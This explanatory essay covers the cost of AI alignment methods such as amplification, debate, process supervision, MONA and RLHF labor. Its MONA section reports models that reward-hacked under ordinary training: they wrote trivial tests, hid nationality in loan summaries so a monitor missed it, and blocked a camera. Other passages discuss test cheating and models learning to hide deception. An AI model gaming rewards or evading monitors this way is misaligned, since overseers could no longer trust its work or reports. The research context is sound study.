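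The same arrangement can produce ratings. Christiano compared it to a team of 20 people overseeing one person who is very slightly smarter than any of them. To evaluate the accelerator design, one copy could check whether the magnets are strong enough, another whether the cooling is adequate, and others the steps within each of those calculations. The overseer would approve the design because its parts had passed these checks, without following the whole argument.

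This reply assumes that hard problems divide into parts that somebody can judge. Hubinger suggests that intuitive flashes of insight may be an exception. If important discoveries depend on them and a tree of people consulting one another can't reproduce them, imitative amplification will fall short of its rivals. The reply also assumes that the overseer can draw out what the copies have learned. A model may be able to use a pattern it learned from millions of training examples even though no question from the overseer brings it out.

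A team of copies can act badly even if each copy is trying to help, and some critics thought that organizing the copies safely was the entire alignment problem. Finally, the new model must behave well in situations that did not occur in training, which better ratings alone can't guarantee. Christiano saw no fundamental reason why this was impossible, but he thought it looked very hard.

In a critique that MIRI published with Christiano's replies, Yudkowsky said he could see no single concrete setup in which the whole scheme worked. Christiano's answer to one objection seemed to him to make other difficulties worse. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* points out that an analysis of amplification has to treat people as reasoners with limited computing power, and that no existing model of such reasoners shows that a scheme of people consulting copies of themselves would work.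 Amplification could still work without such a theory, since engineers often build things before anyone can analyze them, but Christiano's confidence rested on plausibility arguments until researchers could run experiments.

Debate helps the overseer by having one AI defend a proposal and another attack it, so the overseer has to settle only the points on which they disagree. Christiano found it intimidating to imagine a judge who knows no calculus deciding a debate between two quantum physicists. He considered it an open question whether debate favors true answers or merely those that are easy to defend.

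### The overhead calculation

In *AI control on the cheap*, Christiano argued that using hundreds of model runs to judge one action need not require a prohibitive amount of computation overall, because the overseer takes part in only a small fraction of training. Once the agent has learned to predict the overseer's judgements, it acts without consulting the overseer.

Let f be the fraction of training episodes that the overseer judges, and k the number of model runs each judgement takes. If an unjudged episode takes one run, judging adds an average of f × k runs per episode.

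| Episodes judged (f) | Runs per judgement (k) | Added computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 30% |
| 1% | 10 | 10% |

In the top row, judging doubles the computation. Christiano suspected that society could cope if aligned AI cost 10% more, or perhaps even twice as much, so every row falls within that range. He still thought researchers should aim for no overhead, because designs with apparently minor inefficiencies often turn out to be completely impractical. The table's figures include computation but not the wages of the human judges.

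The bottom row corresponds to a general claim Christiano makes about alignment methods. Suppose researchers can build an aligned system that is only 10% as efficient as its unaligned counterpart. Nobody would buy it, but a developer could use it to oversee a more efficient system. Each judgement would take ten times the usual computation, so if the overseer judged 1% of episodes, training would take 10% more computation.

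For f to be small, the system must learn from episodes that nobody judged. Christiano suggests giving it a cheap reward R, such as money earned, in every episode. In a randomly chosen fraction f of episodes, the overseer also works out the approval rating A, and the system receives a correction of (A − R)/f. The average reward is then

R + f × (A − R)/f = A,

so over many episodes the system trains on approval, even though the overseer rarely supplies it.

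This trick makes the reward noisy, which slows learning. If the substitute reward is 0.5 and the approval rating is 0.6, judging 1% of episodes means a correction of 10 in one episode out of a hundred and none in the rest. Christiano improves on this by training another model to predict the approval rating and using its prediction as the substitute reward. If the prediction is typically off by 0.01, the corrections are about 1, which is no larger than the rating scale. So f, the fraction of episodes judged, can be about as small as the predictor's typical error.

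The formula leaves out any extra episodes needed because of the noise. If training takes m times as many episodes, it costs m(1 + fk) times as much as ordinary training. For example, with an overhead of 10% and twice as many episodes, training costs 2.2 times as much.

An overseer who judges few episodes can also miss rare misbehavior. Suppose a system behaves badly in 100 out of a million episodes. An overseer who judges a random 1% of the episodes has a 63% chance of seeing at least one of the bad ones. An overseer who judges 0.1% has a chance of about 10%. Christiano acknowledges that the need to handle adversarial errors limits how rarely the overseer can judge. He proposes choosing the most informative episodes instead of random ones, which would help if the predictor can predict where it is likely to err.

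The agent might also have some overhead in operation. An agent trained on money earned has to predict only money, while one trained on a long deliberation has to predict how the deliberation would end. With a network of the same size, the second agent might have less capacity left for the task, or time to consider fewer possible actions. Christiano's equation doesn't settle this, because it describes which action the agent should choose, not how much computation it takes to find that action.

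Kokotajlo's quick impression was that amplification does decently on date competitiveness but less well on cost and performance. Christiano thought that if reinforcement learning works well enough, even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving it up altogether.

### Hubinger's comparison of proposals

In 2020, Hubinger judged amplification and other ways of building safe advanced AI by his two standards, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. His judgements were conditional and included no measurements.

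| Proposal | Could a team afford the training? | Would the system be good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, with tools for inspecting the model | Expensive in complex or real-world environments | If the environment rewards every ability people want |
| Imitative amplification | Probably for cognitive work, not for fine motor control | If people can break hard problems into easier ones |
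| Approval-based amplification | Possibly more easily than imitation, because judging is easier than producing | Could beat imitation, or lose to convincing bad ideas |
| Recursive reward modeling | Needs human feedback but no demonstrations | Can learn long-term strategies that approval would not reward |
| Debate | Similar training worked in games, but human judges limit the data | Very strong in theory, uncertain in practice |
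| Microscope AI | Training is probably affordable, extracting the knowledge may not be | If better-informed people can do the job without AI agents |
| STEM AI | Depends on how hard science is for machine learning | Only for science, engineering and mathematics |

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes recursive reward modeling, in which developers train an agent against a reward model, as in RLHF, and that agent then helps people give feedback on the next one. The paper sets a stricter standard than Christiano's 10%, requiring that training aligned agents have no disadvantage in cost or performance.

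The three methods that train on human answers or feedback with help from earlier models (imitative amplification, approval-based amplification and recursive reward modeling) differ in how much freedom they give the system. Perfect imitative amplification would be equivalent to a huge tree of people consulting one another, which Hubinger thinks developers could hope to make safe by choosing and instructing the people. With approval-based amplification, the tree also contains models trained to win approval, so it can include ideas no person would have had and arguments designed to fool the judge. Recursive reward modeling adds strategies whose benefits come only later. Hubinger notes that this extra freedom could make the system both more competitive and more dangerous. This is a problem for the low-tax thesis, because the changes that bring an alternative's performance closer to that of outcome-based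 training also bring back some of outcome-based training's risks.

Debate has the best theoretical result. Researchers have proved that arbitrarily strong debaters who can cross-examine each other can convince a judge with limited time of the answer to any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. The corresponding results for approval-based amplification and recursive reward modeling cover only NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Hubinger warns that the difference may matter little in practice, since no real model is arbitrarily strong.

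Microscope AI and STEM AI avoid competing with outcome-trained agents by doing less. In microscope AI, developers train a model only to predict data, then inspect its internals to learn what it has discovered. That might be enough for a chief executive who makes a few important decisions a year, but not for a company that needs millions of small decisions and couldn't afford to have a person make each one. STEM AI works only on technical problems and learns nothing about people. This makes it harder for the system to deceive people, but it also makes the system useless for alignment research.

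In Hubinger's versions of amplification, a person helped by the model also checks it for deception or other dangerous behavior. If models are too opaque to pass this check, the developer will have paid for training and have nothing to deploy, however small f × k is. Training the model to pass could solve this, but it takes more oversight and may teach the model to hide what the overseer is looking for.

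## What experiments show about approval, process and outcome rewards

Early tests of alternatives to outcome-based training used school mathematics, where researchers could reward a language model for each step of its reasoning (process supervision) or only for its final answer (outcome supervision). Process supervision resembles approval-based training because somebody has to judge whether each step makes sense, whereas outcome supervision requires only an answer key.

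### Rewarding each step

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They started from a language model with 70 billion parameters. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate full solutions written by people. For outcome supervision, they had it write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on the ones that ended in the right number, and repeated the cycle. To test each model, they had it write 96 solutions per problem and graded its most common answer.

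The model trained to imitate worked solutions got 22.3% of the answers wrong, and the model trained on answers got 23.5% wrong. Outcome supervision did almost as well and took far less human work, because people supplied only a number for each problem instead of a worked solution.

The models differed more in their reasoning. Human checkers found a wrong step in 11.4% of the imitating model's solutions that had the right answer, and in 19.8% of the other model's. Per thousand problems, that is about 89 right answers with faulty reasoning for the imitating model and 151 for the other. One faulty solution included the statement that there are two days in a day but still reached the right number of face masks. The rates are rough because the checkers often disagreed. They are 4.8% and 7.9% if only errors that both checkers saw are counted, and 18.0% and 31.7% if errors that either saw are counted.

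Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models to pick the best solution, some using final answers and others using human judgements of each step.

| Training of the model | Choice among its 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
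| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The reward model trained on answers improved the reasoning almost as much as the one trained on steps. Its predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that these findings may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely produces a right answer. Elsewhere, bad conduct can improve the measured result, as when a system manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

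### The "negative alignment tax" of 2023

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), from OpenAI, reports a larger comparison on MATH, a harder set of problems, using models built on GPT-4. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a reward model learned to predict the labels. The reward model scored each solution by multiplying its estimates of the probability that each step was correct. A ten-step solution with a probability of 95% at every step scores 0.60, but if one step drops to 20%, the score falls to 0.13.

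The researchers had one fixed model write many solutions to each of 500 test problems and kept the solution that a reward model scored highest. With the reward model trained on steps, the kept solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems. The reward model trained on answers did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from science and mathematics exams published too late to be in the models' training data, the kept solution was correct 72.9% of the time with the reward model trained on steps and 63.8% with the one trained on answers.

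The two reward models were trained on different data, so this comparison didn't isolate the effect of the type of supervision. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained both kinds on the same solutions, labeled by the large step-level model, and process supervision still did better. They attribute the near tie in DeepMind's results to the amount of data, since a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. Most attempts at hard problems fail, so learning that one more failed adds little information, while a label on the first wrong step shows where the attempt went wrong.

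Lightman and colleagues called the result a negative alignment tax and hoped it would encourage adoption. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, also from 2023, described the method only as a way to improve a model's capabilities. It put the gain at about 8% and noted the significant labor cost of the data.

The tax was negative in performance but positive in development. A program can check MATH answers at almost no cost, while the step labels required people to read roughly 100,000 solutions, some of which the researchers later discarded. The experiment compared two ways of choosing among finished solutions without changing the model that wrote them, so it did not test what happens when reinforcement learning trains a model to earn high step-level scores.

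### The turn to answers that a program can check

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made reinforcement learning on outcomes central to its training. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. They rewarded it for right answers and for using the required format. They gave it no human solutions to imitate first, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what it could discover. Christiano had identified the same limit as the weakness of imitation.

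For each question, the model wrote a group of 16 responses. The training method subtracted the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response ends up with +1.73 and each wrong one with −0.58. Training then makes responses like the right ones more likely, without anyone having to judge individual steps.

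The accuracy of the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its solutions grew longer during training, and it began to check and revise its own work.

Guo and colleagues had also tried step-level reward models, and they give three reasons for dropping them:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
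- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Labels from models may not be good enough, and labels from people are too slow to collect on a large scale.
- A learned reward model leads to reward hacking, in which the system earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't want. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the process.

DeepSeek found that step-level reward models were good at ranking finished responses, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested. During large-scale reinforcement learning, though, the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation. DeepSeek gives no scores for the attempt and adds that it doesn't prove the approach can't work. For tasks with checkable answers, the result is still serious evidence against the claim that aligning AI can be cheap, because a developer with a strong commercial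 interest in performance tried step-level rewards and decided against them.

Imitation did better than reinforcement learning in one of DeepSeek's experiments. A model with 32 billion parameters that learned to copy solutions from DeepSeek-R1, the finished version of the system, scored 72.6% on AIME, while a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. So imitation can be a cheaper way to get a good small model. But R1 had itself learned from outcomes, and the model that copied it still scored below R1's 79.8%. A developer who wanted to avoid outcome-based training altogether would have had no such system to copy.

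### Tasks without an answer key

DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English, was hard to read, and did poorly at writing and general questions. To make DeepSeek-R1, the company added examples of readable reasoning, further rounds of imitation, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. Even the 66,000 comparisons used to train the helpfulness reward model were judged by an earlier DeepSeek model rather than by people.

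The developers used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because training on them for longer risked reward hacking. In that stage, the score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while the AIME score barely changed.

DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language. This slightly reduced performance, but the company accepted the loss because people preferred readable reasoning. After the whole sequence of changes, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 75.8% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but it was much better at following instructions.

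Guo and colleagues consider scaling up reinforcement learning an open problem for tasks, such as writing, that lack a reliable reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction in explaining DeepSeek's choice, saying that step-level rewards are unnecessary when answers can be checked but that outcome rewards alone may not be enough for subjective tasks. Uesato and colleagues had similarly recommended in 2022 using outcome supervision where a reliable and complete measure of success exists and process supervision elsewhere.

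The low-tax thesis is therefore more likely to hold on tasks without an answer key, because a competitor can't just train on the right answer. But the competitor can still train on a rough proxy, such as user ratings. Even programming tasks are only partly checkable, because the tests may not cover everything the user wanted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a MIRI report, finds that models increasingly cheat on tests, and that cheating which succeeds during training reinforces the habit. A system trained on such measures may score higher than an approval-trained one and still be less useful.

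### Training on an overseer's forecast

Google DeepMind tested approval more directly. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, introduced a method whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. In MONA, it gets credit only for its own immediate reward and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. If r<sub>I</sub> is the immediate reward and r<sub>A</sub> the overseer's approval, the agent learns to choose the action a in situation s that maximizes

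r<sub>I</sub>(s, a) + r<sub>A</sub>(s, a).

Later rewards don't appear in the formula. The overseer is allowed to predict what an action will lead to, but not to wait and see. An agent therefore gains nothing from preparing a trick that would earn reward several steps later, unless the preparation itself looks useful to the overseer. This holds even if the overseer would never detect the trick.

Experiments in three environments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same rewards, so any difference in results came from how the methods assigned credit.

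- **Writing tests.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little. Under ordinary reinforcement learning it learned to write tests so simple that bad code passed. MONA earned less reward but produced better code, as measured by tests the model had never seen.
- **Judging loans.** The same kind of model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, and cash flow did so 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality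 noticed nothing. MONA reached about the best score possible without using nationality.
- **Blocking a camera.** On a small grid, an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw the box go in. By blocking the camera, the agent could score twice. Ordinary reinforcement learning found this trick, and MONA did not.

MONA removes only tricks that need more than one step. In the programming task, the model could still have written code that looked for the expected tests and returned the expected outputs. It could also win approval by flattering the overseer. The researchers propose making each step small enough for the overseer to judge well.

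The quality of the overseer's forecasts also matters. When the researchers added random errors to the forecasts in the camera environment, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, which also made it more likely to find the trick. A developer whose overseer forecasts poorly may therefore have to give up some performance or some protection.

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will, almost by definition, earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. Their example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on present systems, where they consider it good enough to monitor and fix bad rewards.

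The three environments cannot measure that loss. In each, the researchers arranged for the extra reward to come from cheating, so an agent that gave it up lost nothing of value. None contained a legitimate strategy, like the accelerator design in Christiano's dilemma, that was better than anything the overseer could understand. The experiments show that approval can prevent some cheating and even improve the real result, but not that an approval-trained agent can keep up with a rival that has found a good strategy nobody understands.

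### A small follow-up

A practical overseer would also be less reliable than the ones in these experiments. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent preprint, examined this in the camera environment. In the data Google DeepMind had released for a neural-network version, ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases. With perfect forecasts, MONA never blocked it and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

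Heath replaced the perfect forecasts with two learned classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behavior, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the trick. The reward was the difference between the two estimates. The best version never used the trick, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

Heath's best run had 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and Heath attributes the failures to too little training, so the difference of 88 percentage points shouldn't be read as the size of the alignment tax. The lack of cheating is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can hardly do the task may not have learned to cheat at it either. Heath's classifiers also needed examples of the trick to learn from, while MONA is meant to work when the overseer doesn't know what the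 trick looks like.

### When a step-level reward measures the outcome

Because human step labels are expensive, researchers looked for ways to automate them. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four methods that use Monte Carlo estimation, including Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM. In the basic form of this technique, a model completes a partial solution many times, and the latest step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. *AutoPSV* (2024) instead trains a model on final answers to estimate the chance that a partial solution will finish correctly. If the estimate falls sharply after a step, say from 0.8 to 0.3, the method labels that step an error.

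These rewards arrive at every step, as approval does, but they are derived from outcomes. If a step helps fool whatever grades the final result, more of the attempts that continue from it will succeed, and the step will get a high score. Farquhar and colleagues therefore exclude Math-Shepherd and similar methods from the kinds of approval MONA may use.

The danger also appeared in the loan environment when a fixed copy of the decision-making model, rather than an overseer, scored the summary for approval. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, even though it was still optimizing only one step at a time.

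A step-level reward that predicts final success can count as approval only if the prediction rests on the overseer's own understanding of why the step should help. Training on a prediction learned from results is outcome-based training with more frequent feedback. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in between, in which an overseer asks a prediction market how well an action will turn out. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it.

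In mathematics the distinction may matter little, since Uesato and colleagues found that a reward model trained on answers mostly learned to recognize good steps anyway. It matters more where cheating increases the reward. Automatic labels of this kind also need a final result that a program can check, so they are available mainly for tasks on which outcome-based training already works well. On other tasks, where approval has its best chance of competing, someone still has to judge the steps.

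## Human oversight as the main cost

Christiano expected people's judgments of an AI system's work to be expensive. In *Efficient feedback*, one of his posts on Arbital, he explained that a developer can't collect these judgments once and reuse them, because the system's answers change as it learns and an old database of questions and answers can't be used to judge the new ones. People therefore have to keep judging answers throughout training. He thought this expense limited which techniques researchers could pursue, especially in AI control.

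To reduce the amount of human feedback needed, the post suggests asking people about only the most informative cases (active learning) and also learning from cases they haven't judged (semi-supervised learning). The same two ideas kept the overhead low in his calculation for amplification.

### Judging less than 1% of behavior

Deep reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to watch all of it would be too expensive. Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore used an early form of RLHF in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People judged only a small sample of the experience, and a reward model scored the rest. They tested this on simulated robots and Atari games.

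Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model scored every moment of a clip, and training adjusted the scores until the totals R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub> predicted the contractors' choices by the formula

P(first clip preferred) = e<sup>R<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>R<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>R<sub>2</sub></sup>).

The model predicts that 73% of choices will favor the first clip if its total is higher by 1, and 95% will if its total is higher by 3.

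With 700 comparisons, the method did nearly as well on the robot tasks as training on the true reward. On the Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons, the results were mixed. In a driving game, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score, but in Q*bert the agent never got past the first level. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function.

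"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that training on an Atari game took about $36 of human labor, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 of computation. A developer who already had a score to train on would have paid for little more than the computation, so the human feedback more than doubled the cost. The feedback was affordable because $36 is a small sum, and its cost will stay small only if the number of comparisons people make and the time each one takes grow much more slowly than computation.

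Two problems limited how far the researchers could reduce human judging. Choosing the most informative clips, a form of active learning, made performance worse on some tasks. And when they collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. This supported Christiano's earlier claim that the judging has to continue during training.

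### From seconds to minutes

Judging text takes longer than judging a two-second clip. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, which took labelers thousands of hours. Even 2,000 hours would be almost two minutes per comparison. Training their larger model by reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 320 days.

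Supervising the labelers also took up the researchers' time. In an earlier project, labelers had rewarded summaries that the researchers thought were poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a chat room and gave the labelers regular feedback. The labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

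*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that labelers could compare summaries three times as fast as they could write them. After the first 10,000 to 20,000 demonstration summaries, an extra hour of comparing also improved the model far more than an extra hour of writing. This supports Christiano's view that recognizing good work is easier than producing it.

Computation can replace some of the human labor of labeling. When Stiennon and colleagues doubled the number of comparisons, the reward model's accuracy rose by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8. More labels therefore brought diminishing returns. At these rates, a gain of 3.3 points requires eight times as many comparisons, while making the reward model four times as large would add slightly more.

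But a reward model learned from limited data has faults that training can exploit. The one in this study undervalued brevity. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. When the researchers trained a model very hard against an early reward model, the summaries got worse, and eventually higher scores went to summaries that people liked less. One remedy is to pay people to judge the new outputs, so the number of labels a developer needs depends partly on how hard it plans to train against the reward model.

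### What InstructGPT cost

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the human labor behind InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers or ranked the system's outputs. The training data contained about 13,000 prompts with written answers and 33,000 with rankings. The reward model alone scored the outputs for another 31,000 prompts.

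Labelers saved time by ranking several answers at once. Ranking k answers produces k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so the four to nine answers shown for each prompt gave between 6 and 36. The 33,000 prompts therefore yielded roughly 198,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, though comparisons from the same ranking contain much overlapping information. To save money, the developers had a single contractor judge most comparisons, even though two contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

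The final training runs took little computation. Training the largest model on written answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computation) and reinforcement learning took 60, which together is 1.8% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Leike's rough guess that alignment cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3 also includes researchers' work, software, and hiring and managing the labelers. If he is right, the final runs made up at most slightly more than a third of the cost of alignment, and perhaps less than a tenth, with people and experiments accounting for the rest.

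In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike adds that most of this cost doesn't depend on the size of the model, so aligning one ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar effort. Suppose a model costs 100 to develop and 10 to align. If the alignment cost stays at 10, the development tax falls from 10% to 1% for a model that costs ten times as much to develop, and rises to 100% for one that costs a tenth as much. In practice, Leike expects developers to assign larger teams to larger models, so the percentage would fall more slowly. He also expects current techniques to stop working once people struggle to evaluate the tasks, so their fixed cost wouldn't keep the tax low after that.

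### When a judgment takes an hour

The cost of human oversight depends heavily on how difficult the judgments are. Suppose a developer needs 50,000 judgments and has a training budget of $1 billion.

| What people judge | Time and wage | Cost | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of short answers | 5 minutes at $25 an hour | $104,000 | 0.01% |
| An agent's work, one expert each | 1 hour at $100 an hour | $5 million | 0.5% |
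| An agent's work, three experts each | 3 hours at $100 an hour | $15 million | 1.5% |
| A long project, one expert each | 40 hours at $100 an hour | $200 million | 20% |

Moving from short answers to one-hour reviews multiplies the cost by 48, because the reviews take 12 times as many hours and the hourly wage is four times as high. It also adds delay, since 50,000 hours of work would take 100 full-time experts about three months. The labor can therefore be a serious time tax even when it is a small development tax.

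In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike gave the example of deciding whether an agent harmed anyone during a long task. He said developers could still pay people to answer such questions, but that this would eventually stop working. People might one day be unable to understand what the agent did. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* emphasizes a more ordinary difficulty. People could understand any single action given enough time, but the agent takes too many actions. If an agent takes 600 actions in an hour and each takes a minute to check, the reviewer needs ten hours. Checking a random 1% takes six minutes but will probably miss anything rare. On this view, AI assistance is useful mainly because it reduces the human time spent on each action.

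Developers of agents also pay experts to write difficult tasks and to build training environments, which are simulated workplaces where an agent attempts a job and receives a score. Only part of this spending belongs in the alignment tax, because a developer who didn't care about a system's motives would still pay to make it more capable. An environment that rewards an agent for repairing software mostly improves its capability. Reviewing whether the agent stayed within its permissions is closer to alignment, although customers may pay for that too. If a purely commercial developer would have bought $4 million of the $5 million in expert reviews anyway, the tax is $1 million.

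When training InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Much of the labor therefore went into making a better product, so counting all of it as alignment work overstates the alignment tax.

### Letting a model do the judging

A developer can also replace human labelers with a language model. *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (2021) tested using GPT-3 to label training data for smaller models. GPT-3 cut the cost of matching the performance achieved with human labels by 96% on a sentence classification task, by 93.8% on a summarization task, and by 50 to 75% on others. These were ordinary language tasks, and none required judging whether a powerful system was behaving well.

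Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the idea to alignment in a method called Constitutional AI. The method has two stages, according to an outline reproduced by Longterm Wiki, an online reference. In the first, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a short list of written principles, the "constitution", and then learns from the revisions. In the second, an example of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model compares answers according to the principles, and its preferences serve as the reward. People still choose the principles but no longer have to apply them to every pair of answers.

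*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) estimates that a human label costs $0.668, the price Google charged for labeling a 304-word text. The paper's method, in which a model supplies most of the labels, costs about $0.10 per example and reportedly performs about as well. Nearly all of that $0.10 pays for people to label 15% of the examples, while the three model runs per example cost $0.0004 in total. When a model does most of the labeling, the cost therefore depends almost entirely on how much labeling people still do.

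How much human oversight to keep depends on whether the judging model makes the same mistakes as the model in training. Suppose the trained model gives a harmful answer to 10% of questions. If the judge misses one in ten of these, for reasons unrelated to why the model gave them, it approves harmful answers to 1% of questions. If the judge shares the misconception that produced the harmful answers, it approves all of them, and training then reinforces them. Adding more copies of that judge doesn't help, because they all approve the same answers, and their agreement could make the developer more confident in those answers.

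Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of human responses were random, but such errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Systematic errors do more harm, and people make those too. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility. An AI judge that shares the trained model's faults is worse than a human judge in one respect, because it misses the errors the model is most likely to make.

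The problem is more serious when AI systems help align their successors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a program could fail even if no AI tried to sabotage it. Alignment research includes vague tasks whose results are hard to judge, so the work could contain systematic errors that both the agents and the human researchers miss. The developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next system. A low price per judgment on such tasks is therefore poor evidence that the alignment tax is low.

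### Automated alignment researchers

The human cost of alignment includes researchers as well as labelers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of researchers holds back progress in alignment. They built AI agents to work on training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers.

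Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten known faults, including deception, flattery, leaking private information and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method.
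2. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any results, and a monitoring model checked the code. The rules forbade using test data or copying answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trained a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests and rejected it if its general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following had clearly declined.
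5. The agent posted the result and began again.

A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The program combined these scores using the geometric mean, which penalizes a method that improves results on only some of the tests. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 63% but a combined score of 43%.

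The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten faults, they also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

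Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour and paid the human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost $960, and one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. The agent figures leave out the processors used for training and the work of the people who built and checked the tests.

The comparison also favored the agents, which could try about 150 methods and learn from each result, while the human researchers submitted an idea they could not test or revise. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores makes the winning method look better than it is. In Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' methods. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues regard the result as evidence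 for a division of labor in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

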